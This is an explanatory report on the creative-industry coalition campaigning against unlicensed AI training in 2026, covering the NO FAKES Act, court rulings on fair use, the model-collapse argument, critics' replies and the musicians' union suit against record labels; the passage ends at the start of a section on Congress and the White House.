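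The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act unanimously on 18 June, according to IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). Individual members of the coalition did much of the public campaigning for the bill that month. *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026) reported that SAG-AFTRA's members had gathered 16,000 signatures on an open letter. The RIAA also put out its own statement.

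On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual vote but fails if one senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relays a Politico report, says he questioned whether the law might apply to satire from The Onion or the AI-generated images and videos that President Trump shares.

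Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and was aimed at online scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", citing its hearings and committee votes. Neither senator fully addressed Cruz's examples. The satire exemption makes The Onion fairly safe, at least in court, but a realistic political video that is neither satire nor criticism would be harder to defend, because the committee did not adopt the broad exemption for political uses that the studios wanted.

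Cruz may have had other reasons. He and Blackburn had been fighting since 2025 over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI, and he had told Trump that a larger package containing the bill could not pass the Senate. He said on the floor that he was willing to work with her but objected "at least as of now".

There is no sign of a later Senate vote, so the bill still appeared to be pending there in early December 2026. Unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

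### Why AI companies could support the bill

In its 2025 endorsement, the coalition named OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Adobe and IBM as supporters of the NO FAKES Act. At the time, the Authors Guild was suing OpenAI over the training of its AI models.

The bill does not regulate AI training, so OpenAI could reasonably support it while resisting the coalition's demand about training. A developer could copy a million songs to build a music generator without violating the bill. Liability would begin when someone published an unauthorized replica, or when a company distributed a tool built or advertised for making such replicas.

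The rule on tools would not cover most general-purpose generators. If a user made a fake of a famous singer with an ordinary audio generator and posted it, the user could be liable, but the developer would not be liable merely for supplying the software. A developer would lose this protection if its app advertised unauthorized songs in that singer's voice. Most companies would then face fixed damages of $25,000 per product, although the singer could seek her actual losses and the company's profits if they were higher.

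A requirement to license training data would cost a large developer far more than a voice and likeness law, since it would apply to nearly everything the developer copies, not just the few outputs that imitate someone. The NO FAKES Act would also spare AI companies from some future state laws. Google, which owns YouTube, would have to handle takedown notices, but it could avoid liability for its users' uploads by following the procedure.

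This explanation is an inference from the bill's text, and the companies may also want to stop harmful fakes. Their support shows that the coalition found allies much more easily on likeness than on copyright. The bill offered very little to authors and photographers whose main complaint was about training. A novelist could use it against a fake video of herself, but not against a chatbot trained on her books.

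## The January 2026 launch: why then, who took part and what they asked for

The January 2026 campaign returned the coalition to the issue of AI training, where it had far fewer allies in the technology industry than it had on protecting people's likenesses. In 2025, AI companies asked the White House to protect their use of copyrighted work, two federal judges accepted fair use as a defense of training, and one developer agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for pirating their books. The organizers never publicly explained the timing of the launch. They probably expected Congress to take up a national AI law in 2026 and wanted to keep a copyright exemption out of it.

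### The events of 2025

In February 2025 the White House invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan, which would set out President Trump's policy on AI. OpenAI and Google replied in March that developers should be free to train on copyrighted material, according to The Verge (2025). OpenAI called fair use for AI "a matter of national security" and warned that Chinese developers would otherwise get ahead.

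TheWrap's *High Anxiety* reported that more than 400 creative workers and executives signed a letter against both proposals on 15 March. They included Cate Blanchett and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who both signed the coalition's statement ten months later. In a separate filing led by the RIAA, ten music groups asked the administration to encourage free-market licensing and to oppose other countries' copyright exceptions for data mining (RIAA, 2025). No Film School's *400+ Hollywood Filmmakers Fight Back Against AI Copyright Rules* described a fear that the plan would declare training to be fair use. The plan, released in July, did not mention copyright, although Trump said the same day that developers could not be expected to pay for every article and book their models learn from.

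The U.S. Copyright Office had meanwhile given copyright owners some encouragement in a report on AI training, released as a "pre-publication" draft on 9 May 2025 (Center for Art Law, 2025). The Office expected some training to be fair use and some not. In its view, a developer went beyond fair use if it used vast numbers of works commercially to make content that competed with them, especially if it had obtained the works illegally. The Trump administration dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report's release, and she challenged the dismissal in court. The Center for Art Law counted more than 40 pending lawsuits over AI training that summer. Judges may find the report persuasive, but it does not bind them.

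In June two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within two days of each other. In the first case, Bartz v. Anthropic, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers sued the developer of the chatbot Claude. Judge William Alsup held on 23 June that training on their books was fair use, because Anthropic used them to train a model to produce something different. He compared the plaintiffs' fear of a flood of competing books to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competition for authors. But he held that fair use did not excuse Anthropic for downloading more than seven million books from pirate websites and keeping them in a permanent library.

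Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on 25 June in Kadrey v. Meta, a suit by 13 authors, but his reasoning was much better for copyright owners. He thought AI-generated books could flood the market for human-written ones, which would make training without permission illegal in many circumstances. The authors lost because they offered hardly any evidence of such harm.

Alsup then allowed the owners of the pirated books to sue Anthropic as a class, which gave the company a strong reason to settle. US law generally lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 for willful infringement. For about 500,000 books, the total could have been from $375 million to $75 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book. IPWatchdog describes this as the largest copyright recovery. The settlement received final approval in July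 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Andrea Bartz signed the coalition's statement.

The settlement supports the coalition's argument less than its size suggests, because Anthropic had already won on training and was paying for piracy. It covered past conduct and gave the company no license for the future. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys one copy of each book and scans it can train on the scans without paying the authors anything more. Piracy was common enough, though, that the case encouraged other lawsuits. IPWatchdog reports that two professors sued Apple in October 2025, alleging that it had trained its AI on a pirated collection called Books3.

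Federal politicians were also arguing over state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft a national law. These efforts could not change fair use directly, because copyright is already federal, but they put at risk state laws that the coalition's members wanted, including laws on voice and likeness. They also threatened bills such as California's AB 412, which would make developers tell copyright owners how they had used their material. The Writers Guild of America West supported that bill, according to WGA West's *Artificial Intelligence*.

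The coalition seems to have made no public statement about any of these events when they happened, and its launch announcement, as Allegro printed it, does not mention them. Its members and their allies spoke publicly instead. Before the Action Plan came out, the Copyright Alliance, a copyright owners' group that was not a member, launched a campaign under the slogan "Strong IP Strong AI Strong US". The coalition made a similar appeal to national strength in January, when it warned that unlicensed copying threatened "America's AI superiority".

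The announcement also called the copying illegal and said licensing was "consistent with established law". That was too confident for January 2026. The two US judges who had ruled on fair use in training generative models had both sided with the developer on the training itself, though one expected most developers to lose in future.

### Was Congress considering an exemption?

Before the launch, an organization called Shape Advocacy announced the campaign to creative groups. The Writers Guild of Ireland's *Human Artistry Campaign* (2026) shared the appeal for signatures, which warned that some in Congress were considering "proposals that would exempt AI training from copyright". The appeal gave no bill number and named no member of Congress.

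No bill of that kind is known to have been before Congress at the time. Most of the bills on training that lawmakers had introduced would have helped copyright owners. WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence* lists two that the eastern branch of the Writers Guild endorsed. One would require developers to disclose the copyrighted works they use, and the other, Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act, would let copyright owners subpoena training records. Lawmakers may have discussed an exemption privately, and Trump's December order had started work on a national law that could have included one, but the public evidence does not prove the claim.

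The campaign's public wording on launch day was easier to defend. According to PetaPixel, the campaign wrote that "Big Tech is trying to change the law". OpenAI and Google had asked the government for help, but OpenAI would probably reply that it wanted the government to confirm existing law, since fair use is already part of copyright.

The appeal also credited more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, Damon Albarn and Annie Lennox, with helping to "defeat a similar move in the U.K." The British government had in fact proposed an exemption for AI companies in December 2024, and its consultation closed the following February amid protests from the creative industries and some senior lawmakers, according to Fortune (2025). Unlike the exemption the appeal described, the British one would have let copyright owners opt out. Ministers backed away from the plan during 2025 but had not settled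 on a replacement by January 2026, so it was somewhat premature to call the plan defeated.

### The launch on 22 January 2026

On the day of the launch, signatories posted the same image of visual static on their social media accounts. The Authors Guild called it a "visual traffic jam", invited its members to "join the jam" and told them to look for the same message in newspapers and at bus stations. Another campaign image showed the slogan over handwritten signatures, with the letters A and I in "innovation" in blue.

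Moiya McTier, by then the coalition's senior advisor, was the only person quoted in the announcement. She said the static stood for a future that was "bland and devoid of human creativity". She was fairly friendly to technology companies as potential customers, saying that America wins when they work together with creators and proposing licensing as a solution that would benefit both.

Shape Advocacy described the campaign as a partnership with The New York Times and other media organizations, including a full spread in the newspaper. The Initiative Urheberrecht (2026), a German alliance of authors' groups that backed the campaign, also described cooperation with the Times and a full-page advertisement there. The launch announcement referred only to "major news outlets". It is unclear from these accounts whether the Times sold, discounted or donated the space, so "partnership" may mean little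 more than an advertising deal.

The Times had a strong interest in the outcome. It had been suing OpenAI and Microsoft over AI training since December 2023, and in May 2025 it licensed its articles to Amazon. It was not on the coalition's membership list, but it belongs to a publishers' association, the News/Media Alliance, that was a founding member.

### Founders, later members and backers

News reports did not distinguish between the groups that founded the coalition, those that joined later and those that only supported the January 2026 campaign. Three membership lists make it possible to tell them apart. The first is the founding list that the RIAA released on 16 March 2023. The second is in IMPALA's *HUMAN ARTISTRY CAMPAIGN ADDS 25+ NEW MEMBERS* (2023), which the European independent labels' association posted when it joined. The third is in Human Artistry Campaign's *Core Principles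 for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, on a November 2024 copy of the coalition's website. A group could have joined long before it first appears on a list, so the table gives the latest possible joining dates.

| Group | Status in January 2026 | In the coalition by | What it had said or done about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIAA (record companies) | Founder | 16 March 2023 | Asked the White House for free-market licensing in March 2025 |
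| SAG-AFTRA (actors, broadcasters, singers) | Founder | 16 March 2023 | Joined a court brief against unlicensed training in November 2025 |
| NFL Players Association (football) | Founder | 16 March 2023 | No known statement on training |
| Professional Photographers of America | Founder | 16 March 2023 | Has campaigned for a law requiring licenses for training |
| The NewsGuild (journalists) | Later member | 6 April 2023 | Began its own campaign, "News, Not Slop", in December 2025 |
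| Directors Guild of America | Later member | November 2024 | No known statement on the January 2026 campaign |
| American Society of Media Photographers (ASMP) | Later member | November 2024 | Supported a copyright bill for visual artists in December 2025 |
| Writers Guild of America | Probably a backer only | On none of the three lists | Joined the same brief as SAG-AFTRA |

The Writers Guild's role in the January 2026 campaign is unclear. The website No Film School names it among the unions involved, along with SAG-AFTRA, The NewsGuild and the football players' association. But both branches of the Guild publish long lists of what they have done about AI, and neither list mentions the coalition or the campaign, even though the western branch updated its list in November 2026, ten months after the launch. The Guild may have joined the coalition after November 2024, or it may have lent its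 name without doing much else. Both branches also belong to the International Affiliation of Writers Guilds, which was a coalition member by November 2024.

The Guild clearly agreed with the campaign's main point. In November 2025 both branches and SAG-AFTRA supported Thomson Reuters in its lawsuit against Ross Intelligence, which had copied summaries of court cases to train a legal search tool. In October 2026 they joined the Directors Guild and the American Federation of Musicians in a brief supporting the Times against OpenAI and Microsoft. WGA West says the brief concerned the use of members' "scripts, programming and music" without consent.

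Several groups added the joint slogan against unlicensed training to campaigns of their own that suited their members better. NewsGuild-CWA's *STANDING UP TO PROTECT JOURNALISM FROM AI SLOP* (2025) announced a week of action by journalists worried that AI was eroding trust in news. The union had just won its arbitration against Politico, so its dispute was with publishers as well as AI developers. ASMP's *Advocacy Campaigns* describes the group's support for the Visual Artists Copyright Reform Act, a bill that dealt specifically with its members' field.

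Between its founding and the November 2024 list, the coalition also added stage directors, choreographers, audiobook narrators, film crews, two teachers' unions and dozens of foreign music organizations. The baseball, football and hockey players' associations remained, but no other athletes' union had joined. BandLab, a music app that had joined in 2023, was not on the list. The Motion Picture Association had never joined, and Black Enterprise called it "notably absent" from the January 2026 campaign.

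### How many people signed

The signature counts differ mostly because of timing. PetaPixel and Engadget's *A-List creatives sign up to fight AI* both reported more than 700, as did the first version of TheWrap's story, *Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett and Joseph Gordon-Levitt Among 700 Supporters*. TheWrap then retitled the story *Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett Among 800 Creatives Condemning Big Tech* and explained that the number had risen above 800 the same day. IPWatchdog's count of "nearly 800" falls between the two.

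The figure of more than 1,000 comes only from Briefly, which gave it in a summary of a reply to the campaign's critics. It is plausible because the website kept inviting people to sign.

These figures all count individuals, not the coalition's member organizations. The campaign called them "creator signees", and they included actors, musicians, novelists, filmmakers and photographers. Hypebot lists all four original members of R.E.M. by name, so one band could account for several signatures. Fran Drescher, president of SAG-AFTRA during the 2023 strike, also signed. It is unclear whether the organizers added everyone who filled in the website's form or only people with recognizable careers.

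The coalition seems to have chosen the January 2026 signatories selectively. In October 2024 it asked people to sign a one-sentence statement calling unlicensed AI training "a major, unjust threat" to creators' livelihoods. Hypebot's *Human Artistry Campaign seeks signatures for AI Training statement* (2024), as updated, reports more than 13,500 signatures. The January 2026 campaign was on a very similar subject and had far fewer names, but a large share of them were famous.

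Many signatories were already suing AI companies. The Authors Guild thanked 13 of its members by name for signing, and nine of them, including Jodi Picoult, Jonathan Franzen and Scott Turow, were plaintiffs in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

### What the campaign demanded

Participants signed a short text, while the coalition made more detailed demands in its launch announcement. In the short text, the signatories accuse large technology companies of building AI platforms with American creators' work "without authorization or regard for copyright law". They ask the companies to use "licensing deals and partnerships" instead, and acknowledge that some already do. They conclude that the country can have fast-developing AI and still respect creators' rights.

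The announcement also calls for a "healthy enforcement environment", which presumably means lawsuits and courts willing to punish infringement. It adds that creators must keep the right to opt out of training altogether. Signatories who read only the short text had not endorsed either point.

Reporters understood the opt-out demand in opposite ways. PetaPixel wrote that the campaign treated "opt-out mechanisms" as a practical step, while No Film School wrote that creators "must opt in". No Film School's version is closer to the coalition's founding principles. By November 2024 the coalition had made the heading of its third principle firmer, changing it from a demand for authorization, licensing and compliance with the law to one for "authorization and free-market licensing from all rightsholders".

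In the announcement, the right to refuse belongs to "creators", but many creators do not own their work. If creators themselves could opt out, a singer could stop her label from licensing her recordings for AI training. The coalition may have meant both creators and owners. If it meant only creators, it was asking the RIAA's members to give up some of their control.

The announcement says only one thing about payment, which is that licensing compensates creators for authorized uses. It does not propose a price or a way to divide the money between a company and the people whose work it owns. According to Complete Music Update, the campaign did not include musicians' complaints that the major labels are secretive about their AI deals.

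The filmmaking website No Film School described the campaign as pushing for legislation on transparency, consent and compensation. The coalition's founding principles do call for complete records of training data, but neither of the January 2026 texts mentions transparency or calls for legislation from Congress. The texts include a complaint about deepfakes but no demand about voices or likenesses, so they offered the football players' association very little.

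### Do existing licenses prove there is a market?

The coalition answered the objection that licensing is impractical by pointing to deals that AI companies had already signed. Engadget recalled that OpenAI had once argued it was "impossible" to train AI without copyrighted material. The coalition responded that companies should buy the material they need.

The deals do show that some licensing is possible. Music companies had licensed recordings to Udio and Suno, and news publishers had made agreements with several developers. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors of some nonfiction books $2,500 each to let a technology company train on a title for three years, and they could refuse. That offer is particularly useful to the coalition because it involved individual authors and a definite price.

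It is harder to tell what the buyers were paying for. The music licenses also settled lawsuits, so part of the price was for ending them. Agreements with news publishers often let a chatbot display current articles, which goes beyond training. A developer might also pay for clean, well-organized files that it could not easily collect from the web. Any of these deals could make commercial sense even if training were fair use.

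A reader of IPWatchdog raised another objection in a comment the day after the launch, arguing that unlicensed training has not destroyed the market, since some developers are signing licenses while others train without them. That is right, but a market can survive and still be much smaller than it would otherwise be. A developer that expects to win on fair use will offer less for a license, if it offers anything.

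In January 2026, judges were still divided over whether lost license fees for AI training count as harm under the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count them because they considered the reasoning circular. A copyright owner has lost a fee only if the law entitled her to one, which is what the court has to decide. The trial judge in the Ross case had counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, and the Copyright Office took a similar view. An appeals court agreed in September 2026 that Ross's copying was not fair use, but it distinguished Ross's search tool from generative AI, The Rio Times reported.

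The coalition also assumed that money from licensing would reach creators. The American Federation of Musicians, a founding member, later sued Universal Music, Warner Records and Atlantic Records for licensing their catalogs to Suno and Udio without paying the musicians who played on the recordings. AFM's *Human Made Human Paid* describes this as a breach of the union's contract. Screenwriters have a little more protection under the agreement they reached in 2026. According to WGA West, if a studio licenses scripts, or the films and shows made from them, to train a commercial AI system, it must notify the Guild and disclose any payment to writers, but the agreement does not appear to guarantee such a payment.

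### Does unlicensed training risk model collapse?

The coalition's most technical claim was that unlicensed training could lead to "AI model collapse". Researchers use the term for the decline in quality that can occur when developers train each new model on the output of older ones. Rare material disappears first, and eventually the output becomes repetitive or nonsensical.

Suppose a music generator learns from 100 songs, one of which is a polka. It learns the proportions correctly and produces 100 new songs, each with a 1 percent chance of being a polka. The chance that none of them is a polka is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 percent. A second generator that learns only from those songs may therefore have no polkas to learn from, in which case no later generator can recover them. The same happens to other unusual styles until only the common ones are left.

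Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested this with a small language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature in 2024. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next version on that text and repeated the process. When they asked the models to continue a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with differently colored tails. The damage was much smaller when they kept a random 10 percent of the original articles in each round's training data.

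Developers do not normally throw away their old data, so Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested what happens when synthetic data is added to it in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They first used a simple, exactly solvable statistical model. If each generation's data replaced the last, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations, so it was 100 times as large after 100 rounds. If the new data was added to the old, the error never exceeded about 1.64 times its starting level, however many rounds there were. Keeping the old data also prevented collapse in their experiments with text, images and molecules.

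Synthetic data can still be harmful. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in the research literature, some describing a slight loss of quality and others a complete breakdown. They argued that the worst outcomes depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as discarding all human data.

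Developers also choose synthetic data carefully. Microsoft used it for most of the training data for Phi-4, a small model released in December 2024 that did well on mathematics. Software can check whether a generated proof or program is correct and discard the failures, which is much harder with a novel or a song. The leading models kept improving through 2026, even as machine-made text and images spread across the web.

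Licenses make no direct difference to any of this. A model trained repeatedly on its own output would deteriorate even if its developer had paid for every original work, and training on new pirated novels would not cause that deterioration. The coalition connected the two through an economic argument that if developers do not pay, people will create less, and future models will be "left with nothing but synthetic material and slop". The experiments do not test whether people would create less, and the coalition ignores the enormous archives of human work that developers already have.

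The argument is strongest for news, because no archive can cover events that have not happened yet. If local newspapers close because readers get their reporting from chatbots, developers will have no human account of next year's council meetings to train on. Their models might still write well, but they would have less information about what had happened.

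## Criticism of the coalition and what followed the launch, February to December 2026

On 20 February 2026, *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic* (Hogg and Garcia, 2026) accused the coalition of protecting record labels and publishers in the name of artists. Luke Hogg works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology policy group, and Nick Garcia at Public Knowledge, which defends fair use. Supporters of the January 2026 campaign replied in March that creators and companies had never been more united. On 5 June, the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), a founding member of the coalition, sued Universal Music and Warner for a share of the money from their AI licenses.

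### What the critics argued

Hogg and Garcia began with how the music industry had used an earlier law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Under that law, a website can avoid liability for its users' uploads if it removes material after a copyright owner complains. Their first example was a complaint Universal sent YouTube in 2007 about a home video, less than half a minute long, of a small child dancing to a barely audible Prince song. A federal appeals court eventually held that copyright owners must consider fair use before they complain. In their second example, a record label had a lecture by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig taken down because it included short clips of music by the band Phoenix. Lessig sued, and the label agreed to change its procedures.

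Both complaints were excessive, but they are weak evidence for the essay's claim that enforcement laws "hit the least powerful first". Two cases can't show who usually suffers, and a Harvard law professor isn't clearly among the least powerful. The RIAA's lawsuits against more than 30,000 people for sharing music files, mostly between 2003 and 2008, would have been a better example. Independent musicians and photographers can also use the takedown procedure without hiring a lawyer.

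The critics then asked what the campaign meant by "theft — plain and simple" in its advertisement. A developer might do something wrong when it collects works, when it trains a model on them or when the model's output copies them. The law treats these acts differently. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Anthropic won on training and then paid for piracy. The criticism is fair to the slogan but less fair to the statement people signed, which accused developers of using works without authorization and asked them to buy licenses.

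The critics' main economic argument was that a licensing requirement would help the largest rights holders and the largest AI developers. A developer that needs a million songs can get most of them from a few record companies, so it has little reason to negotiate with thousands of individual musicians. A rich developer can also afford licenses that a startup or a university cannot. The EFF, the digital rights group that opposed the NO FAKES Act, had made a similar argument in May 2025, warning that licensing would greatly increase the power of major media companies.

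Hogg and Garcia gave no figures, but good evidence supports half of this prediction. The Copyright Office had also found that licensing works best for companies with large, organized catalogs. The evidence about developers is more mixed. The startups Suno and Udio both obtained licenses from major labels, but only after the labels sued them, and Udio had to stop its users from downloading songs.

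The essay is weakest on alternatives. It calls for courts to punish output that infringes copyright and for developers to be more open about their data. It would "leave the door open to all forms of compensation" but opposes any mandate that would turn the internet into "a toll road". It does not explain why developers would pay to use work for training if they had no obligation to.

*Piracy vs. Fair Use*, published by Garcia's organization, Public Knowledge, treats payment to creators as a policy question separate from whether training is legal. Congress could, for instance, tax AI companies and give the money to artists even if courts ruled that training is fair use. It did something similar in 1992, when it put a small royalty on digital audio recorders and blank media. Hogg and Garcia did not propose such a scheme.

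### The reply from the campaign's supporters

IPWatchdog published the reply, *A Response to Opposition of the ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign*, on 11 March. Its author seems to speak for the Copyright Alliance, a copyright owners' group that had backed the January 2026 campaign.

The author's best point was that if developers can train on a work without permission, its owner has "nothing to offer in a negotiation". An independent songwriter may get a poor price under a licensing system, but she can refuse to sell. Under a broad fair use rule, she could sell only extras, such as clean files or material that developers can't find online.

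This is right about creators who own their work, but many don't. A session guitarist usually owns no copyright in the recordings she plays on, so a licensing rule gives the bargaining power to the label. She then depends on her union's contract for a share of the licensing income.

The author also wrote that "multiple practical, effective ways" of licensing independent work on a large scale already exist, but did not name any. ASCAP, a founding member of the coalition, is an obvious example. A bar owner can buy one ASCAP license to play all its members' songs instead of contacting each songwriter, and ASCAP can divide the money based on how often each song is performed. Nobody has a comparably simple way to measure how much one song contributed to a trained model, so the example shows that mass licensing is possible, but not that it would pay individuals well.

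The reply repeated the critics' worry that only large technology companies could afford licenses, but it then discussed only independent artists and did not address small developers.

The two sides also disagreed about the NO FAKES Act, the voice and likeness bill that was still before the Senate in early December. Hogg and Garcia feared that it would let companies trade in everyone's face and voice through licenses lasting up to ten years. The Copyright Alliance's defender called it "bizarre" for public advocates to want fewer people to have rights. That misreads the essay, which called for narrower rules that "protect everyone" from deepfakes. The critics also overstated the importance of the ten-year license, since ten years is the maximum and some states already let people sign away their likeness for longer.

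The author's evidence of unity was the campaign's 1,000 signatures, the coalition's 180 members and the millions of creators the Copyright Alliance claims to represent. These numbers show broad agreement that AI developers should pay, but they show very little about whether the creators and the companies agree on who should receive the money.

#### Who funds the two sides

The reply called the Foundation for American Innovation and Public Knowledge "tech-aligned proxies" for large AI companies but offered no evidence. Google has listed Public Knowledge among the policy groups it supports, so the charge has some basis in that case. But Public Knowledge has also campaigned for stronger antitrust rules against Google, which a proxy would be unlikely to do.

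Chamber of Progress also opposes required licensing, and its link to the technology industry is easier to document. It describes itself as a technology industry coalition with corporate partners, though it says those partners have no vote or veto over its positions. In October 2024, its *Undermining Fair Use Would Hinder Creativity and Competition* attacked a one-sentence statement against unlicensed training that more than 10,500 creative professionals had signed.

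The campaign's defenders have a financial interest too. The Copyright Alliance represents more than 15,000 organizations as well as individual creators, and many of these organizations would earn money if AI training required a license. The coalition has not disclosed its funding.

### The musicians' union sues Universal and Warner

Senators introduced a new version of the NO FAKES Act on 20 May 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office listed the AFM and the coalition among the bill's supporters, and the RIAA also endorsed it. Sixteen days later, the AFM sued two of the RIAA's largest members.

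The union's case is about contract law, not copyright. The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 24 July against Universal Music Group, Warner Records and Atlantic, relies on the union's agreement with the labels covering work on sound recordings. Article 21 of that agreement deals with "new uses", meaning uses of a recording for purposes outside the agreement. The union's contracts have had some version of this rule since the 1940s.

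A label that puts a recording to a new use generally has to tell the union which recording it has licensed, to whom and for what purpose, and to pay the musicians what they would have earned under the relevant AFM agreement if they had originally made the recording for that purpose.

Suppose a label licenses an old song for a film, and the union's film agreement would have paid the guitarist $400 for the same work. Under the basic formula, the label owes her $400. For some uses, including video games, the agreement instead gives musicians a percentage of the label's licensing income.

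This formula is hard to apply to AI training because no AFM agreement seems to set a fee for recording music that a model will learn from. Universal therefore argues that it owes nothing. Universal called Article 21(a) "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. Warner accused the union of using the court to gain an advantage in contract talks. The union replied that training is plainly a new use and that the labels must pay for it.

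Universal's argument has some force on payment, since a court would have to find a price that the contract does not state. It looks weaker on notice, because the labels could have told the union which recordings they had licensed without knowing what, if anything, they owed for them. The union says they did not, so it had to base much of its complaint on press releases and news reports. It does not know how many of its members' recordings the deals cover, though it alleges that there are thousands.

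The union also quoted the labels' own words against them. When the labels sued Suno and Udio in 2024, they complained that the startups were "replacing the work of human artists" with machine-made sounds and shrinking artists' royalties. In late 2025 Universal licensed recordings to Udio, and Warner licensed recordings to both startups. Sony had settled with neither company and is not a defendant.

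Judge Edgardo Ramos was considering the labels' requests to dismiss the case in mid-September, according to *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026). If he lets it continue, the labels may have to show the union their confidential AI deals. Houghton also wrote that the labels keep all the proceeds of such deals, which is probably an overstatement because Universal and Warner both promised that artists who chose to take part would earn money. The union's complaint is mainly about the other musicians on a recording, whose names seldom appear on the cover.

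#### The union's own AI campaign

On 20 October the AFM launched "Human Made, Human Paid", a campaign aimed at the record companies. Its president, Tino Gagliardi, told Rolling Stone that the labels "cannot pocket profits built on the backs of human artistry". The AFM had by then belonged for three and a half years to the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition whose name belongs to the labels' trade association.

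The campaign's demands go beyond the lawsuit. Article 21 requires notice and payment, but the AFM also wants credit for musicians and the right to refuse. It planned to resume talks on a new agreement with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records on 3 November, and it asked the public to sign a petition beforehand. The union said it did not oppose technology or tools for making music.

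A right to refuse would be difficult to apply to recordings made by many people. If 40 string players perform on an album and one objects to AI training, the label might have to withhold the whole album from training or find a way to remove her part. The parties could let the group decide by majority vote, or limit the right to future recordings. Even with these limits, musicians would have far more control than copyright law gives them now.

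The Trichordist, a blog named on the coalition's founding list, said the AFM dispute was about who has the authority to license the performances in a recording. If owning the copyright is enough, the label alone can give the permission the coalition demands. The union wants the musicians' permission to be required as well.

In June, an international group of artists' organizations made a similar demand, saying that artists should not be pressured into AI deals (Houghton, 2026, *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals*). The groups wanted the future of music to be "built with artists, songwriters and their representatives, not imposed on them".

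The AFM's lawsuit supports the critics' suspicion about the labels, but the musicians do not necessarily agree with Hogg and Garcia about fair use. The AFM is asking for part of the license money, and there would be much less of it if developers could train for free.

### How authors, journalists and photographers get paid

Book authors are usually in a better position than session musicians because most of them own their copyrights and license them to a publisher. They still have to settle whether that license covers AI. When HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 for three years of AI training on a book, it proposed to keep another $2,500. The Authors Guild objected to the equal split, arguing that most of the money should go to the author because the publisher was acting more like an agent than a publisher. The Guild and the Association of American Publishers, which represents publishers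 such as HarperCollins, are both founding members of the coalition.

The Anthropic settlement raised the same question about past copying. For most trade books, author and publisher split the payment equally unless they had agreed otherwise. An author whose book brought in $3,000 would get $1,500 before legal fees. The investigative journalist John Carreyrou and several other writers sued separately because they thought the class settlement let AI companies off too cheaply. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026), a presentation for the nonprofit Creative Commons, lists their case against Anthropic among recent developments.

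Staff journalists have less control, since their employer normally owns their articles. When Vox Media licensed its archive to OpenAI in May 2024, its journalists' union complained that the company had told them about the deal without warning. The French newspaper Le Monde agreed to give its journalists a quarter of the income from its AI deals. French law helped, because it already entitled journalists to a share of what online platforms pay publishers. American law has no such rule, so reporters in the US have to bargain for a share.

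Photographers often own their pictures but sell them through agencies, whose contracts may allow AI training. Getty Images said it would divide income from its image generator based partly on how many pictures each photographer had supplied and partly on how much they earned from ordinary licensing. This favors photographers who have large collections or whose pictures already sell well. A photographer can understand the general method and still have no way to check her payment, which may be what the member of the photographers' society ASMP meant by "an opaque formula".

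These arrangements range from an equal split to no guaranteed payment. A creator's share depends mostly on who owns the work and whether a union or a law gives the creator a claim. The licensing the coalition demands would not change any of these shares.

### What the coalition did after the launch

After January the coalition spoke mostly about voices and likenesses. In the spring and summer of 2026 it endorsed the revised NO FAKES Act and welcomed the bill's growing support, according to MMR's *Human Artistry Campaign Supports Bipartisan NO FAKES Act*. The Recording Academy's *NO FAKES Act Passes Senate Judiciary Committee* also named the coalition among the bill's supporters in June. In RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026), RIAA chief executive Mitch Glazier said he looked forward to the bill becoming law later in the year.

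This is a little surprising after a large advertising campaign about training. Hogg and Garcia had already noted in February that the January advertisement had no legislative agenda, while the coalition mostly lobbied for the NO FAKES Act. The coalition may have put its effort into the bill most likely to pass. Its members also agreed more easily about likeness than about licensing money.

There is little sign that the coalition grew or ran a second round of advertisements. In March its supporters gave its membership as "180+", the same figure as in January. The coalition does not appear to have filed a court brief on AI training in its own name in 2026. Its members did the legal work themselves. In October, for example, SAG-AFTRA, the Directors Guild and the AFM supported The New York Times against OpenAI.

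### Congress and the White House

By early December, Congress had passed no law on AI training, though lawmakers had introduced several proposals and held hearings. The White House took a position that both sides could partly accept.

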